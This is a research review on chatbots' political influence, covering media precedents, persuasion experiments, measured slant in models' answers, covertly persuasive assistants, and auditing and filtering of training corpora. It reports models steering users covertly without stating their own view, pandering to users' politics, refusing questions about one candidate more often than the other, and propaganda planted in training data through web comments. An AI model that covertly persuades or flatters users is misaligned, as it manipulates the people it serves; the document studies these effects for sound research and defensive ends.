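The effect of Fox News on presidential elections increased between 2000 and 2008 as its audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. Among people who watched more because the channel had a convenient number on their cable system, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by an estimated 0.3 percentage points. A chatbot that people consult every day could have a similar cumulative effect, but experiments with single conversations cannot measure it.

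Wartime radio is an extreme case of broadcast propaganda. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared Rwandan villages with good and poor reception of RTLM, a station that urged violence against the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, and attributed about 10% of the violence to its broadcasts. Much of this effect spread from villages that could hear the station to neighbouring ones. An experiment that studies people one at a time would miss such spillovers.

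Broadcasts can also work against the side they favour. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and others (2014) studied Croatian villages that happened to receive Serbian public radio years after the war between the two countries. Many Croats listened mainly for the non-political programmes. Villages with reception voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti. People also use chatbots mostly for non-political purposes, and propaganda they recognise as hostile could have the same result.

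Election campaigns usually have much smaller effects than these. Across 49 field experiments, the best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and canvassing on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The best estimate for television and online advertising is also zero, though it is based on less evidence. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In 2008, canvassing, calls and letters to a sample of 56,000 Wisconsin voters did not increase support for the candidate they promoted and may have reduced it.

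Canvassing can work better on issues than in general elections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite field experiments in which long, personal conversations on the doorstep durably changed political attitudes. Canvassing may therefore fail in general elections mainly because voters already know the candidates and have a party.

### Why survey experiments and field studies are hard to compare

A campaign video gains 13.5 points in a survey, while advertising in real elections moves votes by less than one point. Most of that difference must come from how researchers measure the effect, not from the medium. The same problem affects studies of chatbots, so these results don't show that chatbots are many times more powerful than advertising.

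Survey participants are paid to receive the message, but real voters can skip an advertisement or close a chat window, and those who stay may already be sympathetic. A referee quoted in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) made this point about Lin and colleagues' experiment, and added that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments.

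The surveys also usually ask for an opinion within minutes, before the other side has replied. A field study counts votes days or months later, after people have heard from both campaigns, their friends and the news. When campaigns contact voters long before an election and measure the result immediately, they often find an effect that disappears by election day.

Exposure differs in the opposite direction, since a Fox News viewer may have watched for months, while a participant in these experiments talked with a chatbot once. A field estimate also applies only to people whose viewing changed because the channel became available, and they may be easier or harder to persuade than the average chatbot user.

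Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. But they concluded that traditional campaigns could reach many more people, because few voters would agree to talk with a campaign's chatbot. A developer that slanted its own popular chatbot would not have to pay to reach the people who already use it.

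If a conversation with a chatbot moves the stated vote by 2.1 points and a third of that lasts, the lasting effect is 0.7 points per person. By this rough calculation, about 70% of voters would need to have such a conversation, with nobody arguing for the other side, to match the Fox News effect of about 0.5 points across all voters. Fewer would be needed in a contest between little-known candidates, or if the effects of repeated conversations added up.

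### Evidence on conversion

The average opinion can shift a lot without anyone changing sides. Another referee pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. Some of these people had probably started close to the midpoint, and some would have answered differently when asked again even without the conversation.

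Most of the change did not last. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If 20% of a population had such a conversation with the AI, the average lasting shift across the whole population would be 0.20 × 1.9, or about 0.4 points.

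Changes in belief in conspiracy theories have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

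| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, British policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, American candidates | About 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, British policies | 5 to 10 months | About 15% |

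One possible reason for the difference is that a specific rebuttal removes a person's grounds for a belief, and nothing in daily life restores them. News, friends and party loyalty constantly influence opinions on taxes or immigration, and tend to return people to their earlier views. However, the table compares different subjects over different periods, and nobody has followed the conspiracy believers for as long as the participants in the last row were followed.

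Costello and others reported in 2026 that chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The participants started out unsure, and the chatbot raised their belief about as much when it argued for a theory as it lowered it when it argued against one. A later conversation that corrected the claims reversed the increase. Beliefs that one conversation can reverse are far from a new set of convictions. Giving up a conspiracy theory is also a smaller change than adopting a new religion or ideology, which none of these experiments tested.

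### China's school textbooks

A school curriculum is a closer precedent for designing the material a whole population learns from. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new high school textbooks, and the government openly said it wanted to shape students' political views. One textbook author, quoted in VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, called writing the politics textbook "an act at the state level" that would influence an entire generation.

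In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) could measure the new textbooks' effect on students' opinions because provinces adopted them in different years. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Within a province, one year's intake might use the old books and the next year's intake the new ones. Provinces that did not change books between those two years showed how much opinions differed between the intakes for other reasons.

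In an invented example, the share of students who call China democratic rises from 48% to 60% between two intakes in a province that changed its books, and from 48% to 50% in one that did not. The effect of the books is then 12 − 2 = 10 points. Without them, 50% of the first province's students would have held the view, so the persuasion rate is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. The researchers found an average rate of about 20% for the views that the government wanted to encourage.

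In a survey taken after they had left school, students who had used the new books trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The books moved their views of China's democracy by about 0.25 standard deviations, while having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of 0.10. One open conversation with a chatbot about basic income moved opinion by more, 0.36 standard deviations, but only about 0.05 would remain after several months if the effect faded as much as the ones in Britain did.

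The curriculum changed several connected beliefs at once, so it came closer to conversion than any of the chatbot experiments did. But students' sense of national identity hardly changed, and their support for environmental protection moved in the opposite direction to what the government wanted. They invested less in stocks and bonds, consistent with their greater distrust of markets, but their political activity did not change significantly.

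The old textbooks were also official, so the study measured the effect of replacing one government message with another. A comparison with independent teaching might have found a larger difference. Peking University's students are also unusual. They had excelled in exams based on these books, so they may have absorbed more of the content, but they are known for being critical of the government.

Students had to study the textbooks for three years and pass an examination on them, while chatbot users choose their own questions and may never ask about politics. But people can keep using a chatbot long after they leave school, and many will use one to write school essays on those textbooks.

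## Whether a quiet slant changes users' views

A chatbot can slant its answer to a factual question, such as what a law does, without openly arguing for a position. It can leave out a fact, choose one word over another, or decline a question about one side while answering the equivalent question about the other. Researchers have measured these quieter forms of slant in models' answers, and several teams have tested whether they change what people think.

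### Uneven answers

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 subjects. They asked separate questions about the content, benefits and harms of each candidate's policies. They asked each model every question ten times, which gave 48,600 answers.

| Question | Measure | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm do the policies do? | Refusals | 35.6% | 16.9% |
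| What good do they do? | Refusals | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| What harm do the policies do? | Average length | 144 words | 165 words |
| What good do they do? | Average length | 170 words | 147 words |

Users can't see this pattern in a single answer. A user who asks about the harm done by Trump's policies gets a reasonable list, and would have to ask the same question about Biden to notice a shorter list or a refusal. A difference in length is weak evidence of unfairness, because the candidates' policies differ and one record may need more explanation. Refusing the question about one candidate twice as often as the same question about the other is harder to justify.

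A model's average position can hide its slant on particular subjects. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, and compared their responses with those of real politicians, judges and voters. Models that looked moderate overall often took strongly partisan positions on individual subjects, some to the left and some to the right. Someone who asks only about gun control gets the model's slant on that subject, even if the model is moderate on average.

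### Advice that favours the model's own choice

People also ask chatbots what to do. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) examined how far a model's own position affects its advice. They used 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They first made each of six models choose between two opposing answers, and treated its usual choice as its position. In a new conversation, a user then leaned towards one of the answers and asked for help thinking the question through.

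Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's position and s₂ the score when the user leans the other way, with positive numbers favouring the model's position both times. Then

influence of the model's position = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the user's position = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own position has an influence of 0 and the user's has 4. A model that scores +3 and +1 favours its own position whichever way the user leans, but less strongly when the user disagrees. Its own position has an influence of 2 and the user's has 1.

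When the researchers asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models supplied it, and their own positions had almost no influence on what they wrote. Companies often test for even-handedness this way, and all six would have passed. The models differed much more when a user asked for help. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Every model pushed its position more than four times harder on moral questions than on policy.

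Across all the subjects, the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it had chosen the opposite answer and in 16% when it had chosen the same one. In 85% of the critical replies, it never mentioned its own view. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, which is a little strong, since users can see that a reply argues against them. But they cannot see that a model with the opposite position would probably have criticised them much less.

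A model can also hold a position that doesn't affect its advice. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user almost perfectly. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity was 88% accurate at identifying which side the model itself had chosen, against a baseline of 53%. Auditors who looked only at Ministral's advice would miss this position, and a different prompt or later training might bring it out.

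The study scored replies and did not measure their effect on users. It also used AI judges and a single wording for each kind of request, so the exact percentages could change with another wording.

### Adapting to the user's politics

Models often shift their answers towards the politics of the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls this ideological mimicry. The researchers asked ten models about ten subjects in American, British and Australian politics, varying either the wording of the question or the information the model had about the user.

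In one test, only a politically loaded term changed, such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions of a question differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Questions with a built-in political premise produced a larger gap of 1.14 points, though some of that may reflect agreement with the premise rather than a new position on the policy.

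Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the answers in that political direction. Answers under the two descriptions differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open models and by 0.61 to 0.68 points in the two closed models with enough usable answers. The user's race, sex, age and education made little difference.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found something similar in longer conversations. The study used language models to play users with various political outlooks who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of the conversations, and recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

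A slant that comes from training persists even when a model mimics its users' views. Suppose a model scores 3.4 on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 5 (liberal) when it knows nothing about the user, and moves 0.5 points towards whoever is asking. Liberals then get answers at 3.9 and conservatives at 2.9. If new training data moves the model 0.3 points to the right, those scores fall to 3.6 and 2.6. Each group still gets answers on its own side of the scale, so a slant of this kind seems more likely to reinforce users' views than to change them.

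It is less certain that agreement from a chatbot strengthens people's views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 weakened attitudes but did not strengthen them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The chatbot flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. Neither experiment tested the effect of months of agreement.

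### Chatbots with a hidden slant

To test whether slanted information affects people, some researchers have given a chatbot a political slant without telling participants. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In the first task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and 81% of their opening messages just asked what the subject was.

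Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative proposals than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less favourable to them. The conservative version also reduced support for liberal proposals in both parties. The liberal version had no more effect on support for liberal proposals than the neutral one, possibly because even the neutral version had made people more favourable to them.

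The second task asked participants to divide a city's spare funds among four services, get the chatbot's feedback and then revise the division. These were the average changes, in percentage points of the budget:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative version | Republicans with the liberal version |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
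| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Participants who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI changed theirs slightly less, but the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

The hidden instructions made the chatbots much more slanted than a normal chatbot. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass questionnaire, while the liberal version declined on none and the conservative version on 6%. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, and many therefore received explicit recommendations.

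Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to isolate the effect of framing. All three of their chatbots gave the same facts about American defence spending, but one appealed to pacifist values, another to economic conservatism, and the third to neither. Users' preferences moved in the direction of the framing. However, a third of the conservatives who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts held their position more firmly afterwards, as did over half of the liberals who talked with the one favouring increases. The result is tentative because 178 of the 514 people recruited did not finish, and the researchers excluded them.

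### Chatbots without a hidden slant

An ordinary model's slant is weaker, and experiments on its effect have produced conflicting results. Potter and colleagues assigned 695 American voters to discuss Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The models were not told to persuade anyone. A control group of 240 people wrote down their own thoughts. Everyone divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task.

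After five exchanges, average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. It rose among Trump supporters and undecided voters, but not among Biden supporters, who already gave Biden 93 points on average. When the researchers counted everyone above 50 as a Biden voter and everyone below 50 as a Trump voter, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than average support did because a move from 50 to 51 counts as a whole vote.

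It is uncertain whether slant caused the shift. Compared with the control group, support for Biden rose by 2.3 points with GPT-4, 1.7 with Claude 3 and 1.5 with Llama 3, even though Llama 3's answers were the most pro-Biden and GPT-4's the least. Among undecided voters, however, the more slanted models had larger effects. Some Trump supporters reacted against an obvious slant, and one wrote that the conversation had made them like Biden even less.

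History provides a cleaner test, because everyone can read about the same event. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. The readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers averaged their answers on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

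| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

With no political instruction, GPT-4o had about half the effect it had when the researchers asked for a liberal framing. The differences were in emphasis. But Wikipedia, the reference point, may itself be slanted. The study also covered only two events and measured opinions right after people read the text.

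In a study by Frantzi and colleagues, GPT-4o moved people towards feminism in spoken conversations of about ten minutes, even when it had no assigned position. It also moved them further when instructed to hold a pro-feminist position than the opposite one. The model's default slant may therefore make it more persuasive for one side than the other.

Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model and found that ordinary conversations had no detectable effect on their opinions. The study was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. When the model was instructed to argue one side, it moved opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with an ordinary conversation.

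*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) also gives some reassurance. People who researched British political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who used a search engine. Instructing the chatbot to flatter or persuade users made no difference to what they came to believe. However, the task was to find facts, which left the chatbots less room to influence opinions.

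Differences in subject may explain some of the disagreement between the experiments. A conversation about two candidates invites comparison, and GPT-4o seems to have a consistent slant on feminism and historical protests. A model's slant on a randomly chosen policy may be weak or go in either direction. Together, the experiments suggest that an ordinary model's slant moves opinion by between zero and 2 or 3 percent of the scale, at least for a short time.

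### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Writing assistants can introduce a slant before the user has finished a thought. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its slant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

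*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others, reports two experiments with 2,582 people that tested the idea on more political subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. When a participant typed "In my view", for example, the assistant might suggest adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. People who had accepted none of its suggestions also shifted toward its position.

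The same suggestions had less effect when shown as static text, so part of the influence must come from writing with the assistant. Perhaps people accept an argument more readily after working it into their own writing. About three quarters of the users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

This is a large shift for so little text, but the researchers had deliberately slanted the assistant and chosen the essay's subject. An ordinary assistant has a weaker slant, and people use it mostly for emails. Writing a school essay with a chatbot is closer to the experiment, since a teacher chooses the subject and the pupil has to take a position.

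### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead let people use a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could import their settings from their usual chatbot, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one before the experiment began in August 2026.

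The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. The second used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the conversation offered a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The third group used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. Everyone was paid for having at least ten conversations a week.

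Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it can come up naturally in conversations about work or money. But after five weeks, only a third of the second group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic subjects on the home screen. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention. Reaching that share without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

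| Result | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the hidden slant is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.069 standard deviations, and the interval for the hypothetical vote includes a small shift in the direction opposite to the slant. The effect did not appear to grow across the weekly surveys.

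#### Why the effect was so small

Ordinary conversations give an assistant few chances to persuade users. Immigration came up in 0.3% of the platform's conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5%. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of those everyday conversations about money and work.

Limited exposure does not explain the whole difference, however. Being in the second group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected only people who received such an argument, the average effect on them was

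0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The open conversation had about five times this effect, so the weakness of the arguments that reached people accounts for a factor of about five in the tenfold difference between the two methods. The remaining factor of about two comes from people the arguments never reached.

The hidden arguments were short and appeared in discussions of something else. The sentences that mentioned basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect probably also faded before the final survey. Among people whose conversations gave an opening for such an argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on recipients was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the general figure. But people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this group, so the comparison is only suggestive.

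Participants who had more persuasive conversations did not clearly change their views more. The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would offer. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the two groups' views shifted by similar amounts.

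In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. A hidden instruction to be positive about social media moved their opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of this shift remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion worked much better when the researchers chose the subject.

Expressing each shift as a share of the whole scale allows a rough comparison with the other experiments:

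| Experiment | Slant | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks | Hidden instruction | 1% |
| Potter and colleagues, conversation about candidates | None added | 2% |
| Shu and colleagues, historical summaries | None added | 2.5% |
| Williams-Ceci and others, writing assistant | Deliberately slanted suggestions | About 12% |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | Instruction to persuade | 12% |

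Only the first row includes people who never received the slanted text. The other experiments guaranteed exposure and measured opinions almost immediately.

### How far the result applies to training data

The hidden assistant worked through a system prompt that made it look for chances to raise one subject. A slant from training usually appears only when the user raises a subject, but it can then affect the whole answer and not just a sentence or two. It can also affect every political subject at once, along with history, religion and economics.

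Exposure would still be modest for most people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. At these rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on any of these subjects and two or three about elections or voting. A slant across all of politics would therefore have fewer than twice as many chances to appear per conversation as the arguments for or against basic income had, and those chances would be spread over many issues.

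Duration could make a larger difference. Suppose that a slanted model pushes opinion by an amount a each week, and that a share r of any earlier shift survives from one week to the next. After n weeks the total shift is

a · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 0.8, about 40% of a shift remains after a month, as in the large British experiments on open persuasion. The total shift is then 4.2a after eight weeks and can never exceed 5a. On these assumptions, the eight-week experiment would already have captured 83% of the effect of a lifetime's use.

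Part of a shift may last much longer, however. If 15% of the effect of each weekly push never faded (roughly the share that remained in the longest British follow-up), the lasting part alone would add up to about 39a over five years. This assumes that the 260th push works as well as the first, which is doubtful because participants with more exposure did not move further. Nobody has followed users long enough to show which calculation is closer to the truth.

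Research on other kinds of judgement gives some reason to expect the effect of a slant to build up over repeated use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their judgement in 33% of the trials in which the algorithm disagreed with them, and interacting with it made them more biased. But the algorithm gave an explicit answer in each of 300 trials, far more often than most people get a political answer from a chatbot.

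The hidden arguments were probably more effective on this issue than they would be on others. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections. On the other hand, they deliberately gave the model a restrained instruction, and did not train it to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources to retrieve. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more wary than ordinary users.

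The experiment is most informative about a company that secretly promotes one policy. It is less informative about a child who learns most of what they know about a distant war from one chatbot, because the child may have no earlier opinion to return to and little else to compare the answers with. China's school textbooks, which did shift students' views, are a closer comparison.

### Few models and many users

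A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Naaman told Science News that changing an election's outcome might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Canvassers for opposing parties partly cancel one another out, but a popular model pushes all its users in the direction of its slant. Pradhan and colleagues warn that opinions could gradually converge around whichever model people use.

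The number of votes a slanted model changes depends on the size of its audience as well as the size of its effect. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* includes a survey, taken a week after the British election of 2024, which suggests that up to 13% of eligible voters may have used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. If the same share of 7 million voters in an American state use one, and a slanted model changes the vote of 1% of them, the result is 0.13 × 0.01 × 7,000,000 = 9,100 changed votes, enough to decide a very close election but few others. The 1% is a high estimate, since it comes from the hypothetical vote on basic income, where votes are easier to change than in a presidential election. The 13% is probably too low now, because many more people use chatbots.

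Competition reduces the overall effect if models have different slants. Suppose that three chatbots have 60%, 25% and 15% of the users. If the first moves opinion one point to the left and the other two move it one point to the right, the overall shift is

0.60 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20 points to the left

If all three lean the same way, the shift is a full point. Training data may matter more here than any one company's instructions, because rival developers write different system prompts but many build their corpora from the same web archives. In Waight and colleagues' recent audit, every commercial model gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. A Chinese speaker who compares several chatbots could find that they agree and take this as confirmation.

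Mimicry also weakens the argument from scale, because a model's millions of users don't all get the same message if it adapts to each user's politics. The argument applies best to subjects on which users show no preference, such as an unfamiliar foreign dispute, and to facts that the model presents the same way to everyone.

### Users who suspect a bias

Users can also leave a chatbot they distrust. People given the covertly persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations, though they did not use it less during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would persuade more people but also make the manipulation easier to notice.

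Users may find it harder to notice a slant that was present from the start than one that appears suddenly. A slant can also attract users, and some participants in Potter and colleagues' study said they would like to talk with an AI that took a side. If people who dislike a chatbot's politics leave and those who share them stay, the chatbot, like a partisan newspaper, has fewer people left to convert. Users sort themselves this way less when a school or an employer chooses the chatbot.

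In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how suspicion of political bias affects a chatbot's ability to persuade. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds.

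Without any message, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Participants who had read the message wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring the chatbot.

Suspicion therefore reduced the effect by only a little over a quarter. ChatGPT was also arguing openly, which gave people something to argue against, whereas a reader of a slanted historical summary may not realise there is anything to dispute.

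The result seems to conflict with the failure of warnings about the writing assistant, and with Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing a bias gave no protection. The results may differ because of what people suspected. DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages named the opposing party and reduced persuasion significantly more than a general message about bias that AI companies try to correct. Hearing that a tool favours political opponents gives users a clearer reason to resist it than hearing only that it is biased.

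This resistance does not depend on whether the accusation is true. In the experiment, the accusation made people less willing to give up economic claims that most experts consider wrong. A government or party that cannot get its text into a model's training data could still limit the model's influence by persuading its supporters that the other side chose the data.

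## Detecting slant and limiting it

Researchers with access to a model's training corpus can search it for one-sided text, and anyone can test the finished model's answers for bias. Developers can use the results to filter the corpus or train the model further.

### Auditing the sources in a corpus

The simplest audit counts the pages from each website and compares the sites with a list of known outlets. Li and colleagues did this for state media in 114 languages. The method takes little effort and shows how the mix of sources changes over time, but it misses text that other sites have copied, which includes most of the official Chinese text in CulturaX.

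Waight and colleagues found the copies by comparing the wording of documents. This method works for propaganda that someone has already collected, but it cannot detect a new campaign or a slant in original prose.

A classifier, which labels each document by its political leaning, can handle unfamiliar text, but its errors may favour one side. In a corpus with 100 right-leaning and 100 left-leaning news articles, the two models that labelled Olmo 3's data would find about 75 of the right-leaning articles and 59 of the left-leaning. A developer who added left-leaning articles to even out the count would make the balanced corpus lean left. None of these audits can find text that censors deleted before the crawler could copy it.

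### Filtering by source and handling comments separately

Developers' filters mostly judge whole documents, often by how closely they resemble Wikipedia or educational writing, so well-written propaganda can pass. Graf and colleagues suggest also considering where a page comes from, for example by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.

Planted pages are so rare that even an accurate filter removes mostly ordinary ones. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 planted pages among a billion others, and a filter catches 90% of the planted pages but wrongly removes 2% of the rest. It deletes 9,000 planted pages and about 20 million ordinary ones. A developer can spare 2% of a corpus, but the filter may remove more from some political viewpoints than from others. A filter that penalises open comment sections would probably remove a larger share of small independent blogs than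 of government newspapers.

Another option is to separate readers' comments from the main text of a page, then delete them or filter them more strictly. Deleting all comments would close the route that Graf and colleagues measured, but it would not affect sites that a campaign runs itself, such as the Pravda network. It would also remove much of what ordinary people write about politics, leaving a larger share of political text from institutions and the press.

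Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. This might catch a sudden wave of posts, but it would also flag genuine comments, which make up most of the new ones. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post. The publishing software WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, so changing its default settings could have a wide effect.

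Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues tested this on planted text and found that rewriting removed the strings that make a model produce gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. Rewriting can therefore stop a crude attack but still leave propaganda in the training data.

### Tracing an answer back to its training text

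OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, links answers from the institute's Olmo models to the models' training data. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also occur word for word in that data, keeps the most distinctive ones and displays documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes a few seconds.

The tool is useful for finding stock phrases. If an answer about Xinjiang repeated a long official formula, a user could see whether the formula also appeared in state newspapers, in critical reports that quoted them, or in both. The tool would miss a paraphrase of the same claim. It also cannot show why an answer leaves something out, or why a model uses "riot" rather than "revolution", since both words occur in a great many documents.

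A match does not prove that a document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the phrase from thousands of other pages. The tool's developers warn against reading a match as proof. To test for cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without the documents, which is expensive to do once and impractical for every suspicious answer. This tracing also requires the full training data, so outsiders cannot do it for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

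### Anthropic's paired prompts

Outsiders can test closed models only through their answers. The most common test is to give a model matching requests from opposing sides, such as to write an essay in favour of each party's health policy, and compare the results. This can detect the differences in refusals and answer length that Potter and colleagues found.

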